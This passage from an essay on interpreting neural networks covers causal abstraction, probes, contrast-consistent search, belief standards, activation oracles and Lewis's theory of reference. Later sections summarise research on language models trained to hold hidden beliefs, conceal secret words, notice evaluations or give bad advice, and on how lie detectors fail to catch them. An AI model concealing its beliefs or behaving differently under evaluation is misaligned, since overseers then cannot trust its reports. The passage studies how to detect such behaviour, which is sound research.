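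This is worse for the interpreter than Putnam's rock. She could dismiss the rock because its pairing covered only what had happened, but this pairing also covers what would happen if someone intervened. Because B1 and B2 have separate places in the new list, she can change either without the other, and each swap has the effect it would have in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, and say that by the standard of control over the network, such a pairing looks "impeccable". The theorem covers only swaps between values that real inputs produce, but researchers normally use such swaps.

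A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, starting with small networks that had learned the shapes task. With linear maps, the scores for two algorithms that compute whether pairs match dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggested the relevant variables were easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect at every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. A third algorithm, which copies the first shape and does everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough for it, since the network seemed to retain the information the algorithm needed.

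They then tried networks that could not do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. A small network with random weights scored over 80% on the shapes task. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, on the task in which John and Mary go shopping and John gives milk to somebody. Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned to supply the right name. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less well.

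An untrained language model can't be using this algorithm, because it can't do what the algorithm does. Probably its activations still contain which names occurred and in what order, and the trained map does the rest of the calculation. A perfect score may therefore reflect what the map and the network can do together.

### One network, many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided the problem of searching by studying networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that every candidate explanation could be checked. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest, and for algorithms that passed tests like the swaps above. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted the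 same network, and the same algorithm fitted in several places in the network.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" if an interpreter counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "both inputs are 1" if she counts only activations above 1.5. The possible activations are 0, 1 and 2 in either case, and they don't determine which threshold to use. She can check which differences the next neuron responds to, but if it responds differently to each of the three values, both interpretations omit a difference that affects it.

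A network can also contain several circuits that are each enough to produce the behaviour, so disabling one may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little data to choose between explanations, as when many probes fit the same labels equally well. More varied interventions help with overdetermination, and a narrower set of possible explanations helps with underspecification.

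The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to the standard analysis, parts of the salmon's brain predicted what was in the photographs. The researchers had tested very many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time on pure noise, 600 tests will give about 30.

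*The Dead Salmons* repeats this with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested many features of its activations for correlation with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were statistically significant, and a simple probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative with some success. According to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests, which was deliberately omitted.

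So the problem with the correlations is easy to fix. The probe is more instructive, because a network with random weights still responds differently to "awful" and "wonderful". A probe can pick up that difference, although the network has never learned to judge reviews. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to random networks and obtained plausible results, and Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations for random networks too.

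### Which maps should count?

If any reversible map is acceptable, an interpreter can learn very little about the network from a perfect score. She needs to exclude some maps, but if she excludes them because they support an algorithm she doesn't believe the network uses, the test becomes circular. She needs a reason she could have given before seeing the results.

Many researchers allow only linear maps. They have a good independent reason to do so, because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a weighted sum can recover some information, the next layer can easily use it. A map that reads B1 by looking up the whole input finds something the network may be unable to use. The results for Pythia also support this restriction. In the model with 410 million weights, a powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even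 before the model had learned anything. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but say they can't justify that formally. Some linear maps also scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. And networks don't always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat a list of symbols and record each symbol's position by the magnitude of its code. No linear map can separate the position from the symbol. They know of no such case in a large language model, but someone who allows only linear maps would miss one if it existed. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption about how networks work, but it could be false of the particular state an interpreter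 wants to read.

Allowing any map but preferring the simplest may only partly solve the problem. This preference doesn't depend on the answer an interpreter wants, and Geiger and colleagues add that networks seem to learn compact solutions. But more complicated maps nearly always score higher, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better score justifies. Researchers who train probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Competing explanations can also be equally simple, as happened with planner and reward pairs. *The Dead Salmons* reports that Méloux and colleagues still had many incompatible circuits after keeping only the smallest ones that worked. It also gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so a preference for simplicity can't favour either.

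A comparison with random networks is easier to defend, because it is an ordinary experimental control. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, and takes the result seriously only if the trained network scores higher. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would beat all of 20 random copies with probability 1/21, or just under 5%. She can also randomise only part of the network, or use copies from early in training, to find out when the result appears. *The Dead Salmons* found that such a test removed some false discoveries made with probes and made other effects much smaller. The non-linear maps for Pythia would fail the test, because they scored 100% on untrained models, which no trained model could beat. But a researcher can't use the comparison to choose between two algorithms that both fit a trained network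 better than a random one, and those are the rivals that trouble an interpreter most.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the restriction that a map should keep working on new kinds of input. Their maps for Pythia had scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but when they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its score fell sharply. A map like the one in the proof would be useless for new names because it looks up each input individually. Sutter and colleagues concluded that generalisation should be central to such tests.

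Geiger and colleagues base their defence of causal abstraction on the same point. They accept the theorem and agree that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers if the maps are unrestricted. They see some use in this, since each map shows how to control the network in terms of the corresponding algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements *explains* the network's behaviour.

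They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the shapes task. One part of it records whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer from all four shapes at once, and nothing records whether the second pair matches. But the first result and the final answer together determine the second result. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair matches too. With a suitable map, a researcher can therefore find the standard algorithm, which has a separate result for each pair, in a circuit that never computes the second result. Changing only the first result is awkward, though, because the researcher has to hold one part of the circuit fixed and rewire the other so that it depends only on the second pair.

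Now suppose the system learns to tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If it judges the two pairs separately, it only has to pass the arrows to the part that judges the second pair, and it should then be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. We have no reason to expect this from the circuit that computes the answer all at once. So if we say the system runs the standard algorithm, we are predicting something that could turn out to be wrong. In work that Geiger and colleagues cite, researchers who had located an algorithm's variables with linear maps could better predict how a model would do on variants of its task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

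This seems to be the best reason for preferring some maps to others, because new inputs can prove the interpreter wrong whatever answer she hoped for. It makes the choice of algorithm depend partly on which new inputs she cares about, and Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restriction may vary with the system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. The choice is still less arbitrary than it is with Putnam's rock. *The Dead Salmons* points out that once a researcher has fixed what she wants to predict, which explanations she will consider and how she will measure error, the network determines how well each explanation does. If several tie for best, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

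The restrictions so far concern which algorithm a network runs, but they don't fix what the algorithm's variables are about. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs stand for shapes and that the output means yes or no. The variables in between get their contents from their place in the algorithm, so B2 is about whether the second pair matches because of what feeds into it and what it affects. If many algorithms fit the network, so do many interpretations of its variables. Even if only one algorithm fits, the permutation argument still applies unless something outside the network fixes what the inputs stand for.

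Errors raise a further difficulty. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats one pair of different shapes as matching. If it is running the standard algorithm, which describes everything else it does, it has misrepresented that pair. But another algorithm, with an exception added for the pair, describes the network perfectly and implies that it made no mistake. This second algorithm does better on the swap tests because it is more accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the standard algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. A researcher can check for such corrections if the network is still learning. If its training is over and nothing around it corrects the answer, she has to decide whether it made a mistake or correctly followed an odd rule, much as Davidson's interpreter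 had to decide about the woman who called emeralds blue.

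## Do tests for beliefs and desires in activations have a unique winner?

A researcher can look for a network's beliefs without working out which algorithm it runs. She decides what she expects of any belief, for example that it is usually true and fits with the network's other beliefs, and searches the activations for a state that meets those expectations. Davidson's interpreter relied on the same two expectations to interpret a speaker charitably. Davidson called them correspondence and coherence.

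A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false relies on correspondence, because the researcher assumes that the network mostly agrees with her labels. In 2022, a group at Berkeley tried to rely on coherence alone.

### Finding beliefs by their consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even when nobody could label the sentences correctly. Language models learn to imitate human errors, and a probe trained on human labels could learn the same errors. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It has four steps:

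1. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. They record the network's activations for each version.
3. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to prevent the probe from simply detecting which word comes last.
4. They train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no).

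Training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probe gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If it gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and if it gives 1 and 0, the loss is zero.

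Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also tried to mislead one model by showing it questions with wrong answers. The model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to have found what the model believed, as distinct from what it answered.

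The loss is the same if "true" and "false" swap throughout. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher score, so they did use the correct answers at that point, and no probe could score below 50%. They also suggested that conjunctions could show which way round the probe is. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, but if all the labels are reversed, it is labelled "true" whenever either part is.

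### Anything that flips will pass

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over other features. Any feature that each question either has or lacks, such as naming an animal, can be used to assign values. If a question has the feature, its "Yes" version gets 1 and its "No" version gets 0. If it doesn't, the values are swapped.

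| Question | Probe for truth: *p*(yes), *p*(no) | Probe for naming an animal: *p*(yes), *p*(no) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each pair sums to one and contains a zero, so both probes have a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two answers to a question. Swapping the numbers reverses the probe's answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues could therefore make a probe give any set of answers by reversing its answers to individual questions. They proved this for a version of the loss modified to remove a slight bias towards low probabilities. The result is more drastic than the permutation argument, which never changes whether a whole sentence is true. Here the rival readings disagree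 about which sentences the network takes to be true.

The theorems show that these rival probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them, and most would be too complicated for a simple probe to represent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, which had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many training runs, the probe instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

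They then replaced the random words with a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the text explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it left out her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes predicted the answer she would have given, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

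The consistency requirement may not have contributed much even to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, made similar predictions. Both methods probably find whatever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by sorting the activations into clusters and removing the differences between clusters before training. This might remove "Banana", but we would still need a reason to think the most prominent remaining feature is belief.

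In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran a simpler test on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the network's last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages to prevent this.

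Better preparation of the data might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann thought that coherence could never be enough. For any property, the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it doesn't add up to one, and this is as true of "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" as it is of "true". They also pointed out that the probe's probabilities aren't the network's degrees of belief. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and it can reduce this to 0.0001 by giving 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the network is.

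Adding more rules of logic would exclude "Banana", but it wouldn't exclude somebody else's beliefs. To predict text from the internet, a language model has to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people think, and their opinions may be as consistent as its own. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to fail for the same reason. They avoided claiming that their own probes had found Alice's opinion, because the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

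More recent lie detectors also have trouble when a model expresses someone else's opinions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight probes from earlier research. Many failed to pick out the false responses, particularly when the probes had to distinguish true from false answers given by the same character.

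### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) have since proposed combining several tests. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out four standards that a state should meet to count as belief-like.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that a probe reads from the state are mostly true, on questions that the network should be able to answer. |
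| Coherence | They fit together logically, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the result. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. |
| Use | The network uses the state as it would use a belief in working out its output. |

They connect accuracy with Davidson's charity. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than about monetary policy. A researcher should likewise test a probe on settled facts. But settled truths share many other properties, such as being in textbooks, and a probe could be detecting one of those instead. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements, the probes scored about 83% on new scientific facts but only 41% on negated versions of them.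 Adding some negated statements to the training data raised the second score to 53%.

The standard of use rules out a different kind of false discovery. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says. These forecasts come entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. In the same way, a probe could extract the truth from a network that treats it as false.

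A state that met all four standards would be a much better candidate for belief than anything that contrast-consistent search has found. But a state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so one might be more accurate and another more uniform, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't give a formula for combining the standards. Researchers have reported that the direction for truth in a network can differ between positive and negative statements about cities, so perhaps no single state meets the standards well. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this, and say that attributing beliefs to such a network would be less useful.

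To test whether a probe finds a network's beliefs, researchers also need to know those beliefs already. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made thirteen language models with hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers. Cooney verified these beliefs by examining the reasoning the models wrote before answering and by checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The detectors that used activations had done well on models told to lie, but did much worse on these thirteen. A detector that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney acknowledges that this was partly because the beliefs had been selected for being readable in the reasoning. Judging the probes therefore required relying on an interpretation of what the models wrote, which is the kind of evidence the probes were supposed to improve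 on.

### The same standards for desire

Desires aren't true or false, so they can't be tested for accuracy. The closest substitute is reasonableness, which may be the only option. Herrmann and Levinstein considered using reasonableness instead of truth as a standard for beliefs, but rejected it because it is harder to test and explains less of a network's success.

Chalmers likewise finds it unclear how to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are. He also discusses causal tracing, which finds the activations that make a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". He suggests extending it to sentences that begin "My goal is that". This could locate the activations that produce the sentence, but the model's real goal might be somewhere else.

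Desires have a coherence test too, but it is weak. We could train a probe to find a quantity that obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule for the desirability of hearing no news, but the expected value of anything obeys that rule. Suppose a network gives a win and a loss in the cup final equal probability, and expects 10,000 people in the town square after a win and 2,000 after a loss. Without news of the result, it should expect 1/2 × 10,000 + 1/2 × 2,000 = 6,000. A probe trained only on the averaging rule could therefore find the expected size of the crowd, or how much somebody else wants the team to win. It could also find the network's desires with their signs reversed, since the averages still work when every number is multiplied by −1. The averaging rule can't detect this reversal in the way that conjunctions could detect a reversal of true and false.

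Uniformity would require the same way of reading desires to work across topics, so a probe developed on chess would also have to work on travel plans. This test is useful and would probably exclude the crowd in the square, but it might not exclude a state that represents what the user has asked for. In an obedient assistant, that state would match the network's apparent wants on every topic. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to find cases where the assistant departed from its instructions.

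Use seems the most promising standard for desire, since a state that never affected what a network did would hardly count as a desire. If changing the expected size of the crowd doesn't affect the network's choices, the network probably doesn't care about crowds. But a state that drives choices may represent only a means to something else, as the plans in the Sokoban network do.

Belief and desire are also hardest to separate by the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but will use them differently. In their example of a test for use, a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the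 model then recommends the newspaper, she has some evidence that the state was a belief about umbrellas. But the test works only because the question includes the desire to stay dry. If she didn't know the desire, the change of advice could equally be a sign that the model now cared less about keeping the person dry.

Economists who measure people's beliefs also rely on a desire they already know about. One method is to ask someone for a probability *x* and pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 0.7, she expects 79 cents for saying so and 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Because she wants money, she does best by reporting what she believes. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a language model can't receive the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

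### What a decoder can't show about function

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem when decoding sentences from brain activity. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, used brain scans of people who had read 384 sentences. They ran the same sentences through seven language-processing networks trained for very different tasks, including translation, matching captions to pictures, and judging whether a text was positive. For each network, they trained a decoder to predict that network's activations for a sentence from a reader's brain activity.

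Each decoder's score depended on how high it ranked the correct sentence in a list of 384. Guessing would place the correct sentence around position 192 on average. Six of the seven decoders did better than chance, and the best placed the correct sentence around position 100. The four best didn't differ significantly, although some were based on networks that had learned to predict words and others on networks that had learned to judge how sentences follow from one another.

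Gauthier and Ivanova concluded that successful decoding shows neither what task the brain is carrying out nor how it uses the decoded information. It would be implausible, for example, to infer that the readers were translating the sentences into French while searching for matching pictures. They recommended that researchers specify which mechanism produces a representation and which mechanisms use it. Specifying these mechanisms matters more for desires than for most other mental states, because wanting a war differs from predicting one mainly in the effects of the mental state.

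### Putting activations into words

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed a more flexible method, LatentQA, which trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and named them activation oracles. An oracle is the closest thing researchers have to a translation manual from activations into English, and it could become part of the thought logger that Chalmers describes.

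The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret. Its input is a text that gives the layer the activations came from, followed by one question mark for each list of activations, and then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers insert the activations at the question marks. If **h** is the oracle's own list of numbers at a question mark and **v** is the list from the other model, they replace **h** with

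**h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|.

This adds the direction of **v** at the same size as **h**, so activations from different sources all arrive at a similar strength.

Training rewards the oracle for producing the right text in about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone an assistant has been told to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, for example whether a statement is true
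- requests to predict up to twenty words or parts of words that came just before or after the activations

The researchers then tested the oracles on models they had trained to hide something. In one test, twenty models each gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. When the secret was an instruction written in code, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. But on one of the three tests with secrets, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express doubt.

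*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations instead of reading the model's states, and then answer as anyone who had read the text could. Such an oracle would be interpreting the model's words, like Quine's linguist, and its access to the activations would add nothing.

To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about a hundred invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave the oracle activations from a text that contained only a name. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% before training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles found some information that wasn't in the text, but the open models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

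### Where the translator gets its vocabulary

An oracle learns to use English words partly from its base model's ordinary training text and partly from answers that researchers supply. When it predicts neighbouring words, the correct answers are already in the text, so no one has to interpret anything. But those words rarely settle whether the model wants something, believes it or is only pretending, so for attitudes the oracle depends on questions and answers that somebody has written.

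Suppose a model has instructions to talk like a pirate. We could train an oracle on answers that say the model wants to sound like a pirate, or on answers that say it believes it is one. The activations are the same in both cases, and the oracle could learn either set of answers equally well. It would then apply "wants" or "believes" to new models in the way it had learned, as would a person who learned English from the same answers.

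The wording of a question can also limit what an oracle can report. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment (ordinary use). The researchers ask with the options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. Averaging is sensible, but both versions contain the word "believes", and an oracle that must choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" can't answer that the model is only considering the possibility of a test.

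In the secret-word test, two oracles could get the same score but disagree about what the model wants. Suppose the secret word is "gold". One oracle reports that the model wants the user to guess "gold", and the other that it wants to avoid saying "gold". Both name the right word, so both get full marks. Karvonen and colleagues do show an oracle describing such a model's goal, but their 21% figure counts only the words. Another of their tests has a similar limit. An investigator using the oracle's descriptions could identify the subject, such as finance, on which a model had learned to give bad advice, but generally didn't report that anything was wrong with the model. That may be because most of the models behaved normally on other subjects.

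The two reports about "gold" describe different wants. If a friend is about to tell the user the word, a model that wants the user to guess it may welcome this, while a model that only wants to avoid saying the word has no reason to care. Researchers could set up that situation and see which oracle was right. They couldn't test two oracles this way if they differed only over a permuted or reversed reading, because every situation would fit both.

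Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles with different training, and those for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored about equally on the questions about invented people. But two oracles that each get 35% of the questions right could still disagree about every one of them. A closer comparison would be to train several oracles in the same way except for one change, and look at where their answers differ. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using oracles built on one language model that differ only in which model supplied their training activations. It reports that such oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

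To apply this design to wants, researchers could train pairs of oracles on answers that describe the same models in different terms, keep the pairs in which both oracles score equally well, and ask each pair what a new model wants. If the two oracles gave different answers, researchers couldn't use the scores to choose between them. If researchers instead trained both oracles on the same answers, matching answers about the new model would be weak evidence of what it wants, because both oracles would have learned when to use the word "wants" from the same people.

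## What else could favour one reading over its rivals?

When two readings fit the evidence equally well, an interpreter needs some other reason to prefer one. David Lewis thought the reason could be that some things are better candidates than others for what a word or thought is about, however the speaker behaves. Other philosophers have looked to a state's causes and effects, its history, or how reasonable a reading makes the subject seem.

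### Green, grue and cappuccino

Lewis built on a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. If that time is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a speaker who calls them all "green" has used the word in a way that fits either property.

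Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, answered that green things really are alike, whereas a tray of grue things could contain both green and blue stones. He called a property natural to the degree that it marks a real similarity, and left it to physics to discover the most natural ones. Other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural candidate, so "green" means green rather than grue. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism.

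A preference for natural categories excludes many of the swaps in the permutation argument. On Putnam's rival reading, "cat" applies to cats in some situations and to cherries in others, and that category is much less natural than the category of cats. The same goes for a reading on which "smokes" applies to Ben whenever Ann smokes.

Naturalness is less useful for the coffee drinker, because tea is about as natural as coffee and neither ranks high. The encyclopedia gives being a cappuccino as an example of an unnatural property, in contrast to consisting entirely of carbon dioxide molecules. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* adds an example from Chomsky. The stuff in the sea contains far more besides H₂O than a cup of tea does, but it's the one we call "water". Most things that people want are like tea in that human interests, rather than physics, mark them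 off. Naturalness also doesn't help with the perverse robot on the grid, since wanting to reach G and wanting to avoid it involve the same square.

Access to activations makes little difference here, because naturalness is a fact about emeralds and not about the network that classifies them. A researcher can test particular versions of grue. If she suspects that a network's "green" state means "green if in the training data and blue otherwise", she can show the network a blue emerald it has never seen and check whether the state switches on. But Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, defines grue so that it differs from green only among objects the speakers couldn't possibly have come across, and no test can use those objects.

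### Is a constraint just more theory?

Putnam objected that any further constraint is "just more theory", which can be reinterpreted like the rest. If we add to our theory of the world the sentence "'Cat' refers to the most natural candidate", a permuted reading can reinterpret "refers" and "natural" along with everything else, so that the sentence is true while "cat" still applies to cherries.

Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a correct reading must actually assign natural properties, not just make true a sentence saying that it does. A reading that assigns cherries breaks this constraint, however it interprets the word "natural".

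That seems right, and it also supports Jackman's answer to Davidson about causes. But Lewis's reply shows only that naturalness *could* settle reference without anyone describing it, not that it does. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) considers someone who stipulates that the real grammar of a language is the one with the most natural contents. He asks why they shouldn't instead stipulate that it is the one with the second-most natural contents, or the least.

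Lewis thought it obvious that our language has a fairly definite interpretation, so something must fix that interpretation. This argument, like his credo about Karl, is more convincing for people than for a network.

### From natural properties to reasonable beliefs

Schwarz and Weatherson doubt that Lewis's theory gave naturalness such a direct role. Lewis explained the meanings of words by the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them, and at the start of *Putnam's Paradox* he warned that he was setting this aside to argue on Putnam's terms. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride later claimed to have decisive evidence that Lewis did hold the direct view, but Schwarz didn't find that evidence convincing in *Lewis on magnetism*.

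On Weatherson's account, natural properties influence meaning indirectly. They affect what it is reasonable to believe, and a charitable interpreter must attribute reasonable beliefs. Those beliefs then help to fix what words mean. Someone who has seen hundreds of green emeralds has good reason to believe that all emeralds are green. She would need much more evidence to believe that they are all grue, since that implies the unobserved ones are blue.

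Weatherson also suspects that "natural" covers two different things, namely how large a part a property plays in the laws of physics and whether a thinker can reasonably generalise from it. Colours play no great part in those laws, yet people can easily generalise about them. Being an electron is highly natural in the physicist's sense, but a person who didn't know this would have no particular right to generalise from one electron to the next. Charity depends on the second sense, and Weatherson argues that everyone has to believe that some properties are reasonable to generalise from and others aren't. Otherwise the emeralds we have seen would support the predictions "green", "blue" and "purple" equally, and we could learn nothing from experience.

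If this is how naturalness works, it constrains beliefs more than wants. Lewis's own argument shows why. Take a function *f* that pairs each possible world with another in which the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. If *C*(*S*) is her confidence in a proposition *S*, and *V*(*S*) is how much she values its being true, then the swapped attitudes

*C*′(*f*(*S*)) = *C*(*S*) and *V*′(*f*(*S*)) = *V*(*S*)

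make equally good sense of everything she does. This is the tea reading again, with whole worlds in place of drinks. Suppose *f* exchanges worlds where all emeralds are green with worlds where they are all grue, and a jeweller is 95% confident that all emeralds are green and very much hopes so. On the swapped reading, she is 95% confident that they are all grue and hopes for that.

Her evidence counts against the swapped belief but not the swapped hope, because people often hope for things that their evidence makes unlikely. Lewis therefore also needed presumptions about "what sorts of things are apt to be believed and desired".

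Schwarz illustrates the difference with Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Her order makes sense if she wants soup and believes that ordering it will bring her some. It makes equal sense if she wants a saucer of mud, Lewis's favourite example of an odd desire, and believes that ordering soup will get her one. Once she can see what the waiter has brought, an interpreter who favours the mud reading must also attribute a strange perception to her. But she might want soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking, and then nothing she sees will disappoint her. Naturalness could exclude the kangaroo desire but not a basic desire for mud, since mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. An interpreter who rejects the mud desire does so because people don't generally want mud for its own sake.

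### A mind that has met only text

Williams (2007) found that naturalness can even favour the wrong reading. As Weatherson describes the case, the wrong reading turns every English sentence that a speaker accepts, such as "The beer is in the fridge", into a true statement about one mathematical structure, and the properties those statements mention are very natural.

Weatherson replies that such a reading can't explain what listeners do. O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if Daniels wants beer and now believes there is some there, but not if he has only learned a fact about a mathematical structure. Since the walk could itself be read as a mathematical remark made in reply, Weatherson adds an example that takes more effort. He and his family once left Lower Manhattan because the mayor announced an evacuation ahead of a hurricane, and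 nobody would go to that trouble with an infant just to make a remark about mathematics.

A language model that only produces text turns some sequences of symbols into others and takes no physical actions, such as walking to a fridge. A reading on which all its states are about symbols is natural, simple and hard to fault from its behaviour. Anyone who thinks that its states are about beer or hurricanes needs an argument that goes beyond its behaviour.

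Theories based on information and use offer one answer. Chalmers points out that researchers already rely on both ideas. They use probes to find what a state correlates with (information) and interventions to find what it brings about (use). In 2024, researchers described a feature of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. Information and use both support reading this feature as representing the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could activate it too.

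Suppose a state becomes active when a text mentions umbrellas, dark clouds and wet pavements, and makes the word "rain" more likely to come next. The state correlates closely with the word, less closely with people's thinking about rain, and least closely with actual rain, because novels and forecasts mention rain on dry days. Its immediate effects are also on words. So the two principles don't settle whether the state is about a word or about the weather.

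Chalmers calls the question tricky. He thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the people whose language they use. Most of the people who wrote about rain had experienced it, so a causal chain leads from the weather to the state. An interpreter who takes that chain into account is using facts about the network's surroundings, which she won't find in the activations. Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that we should use such facts to interpret AI systems in general.

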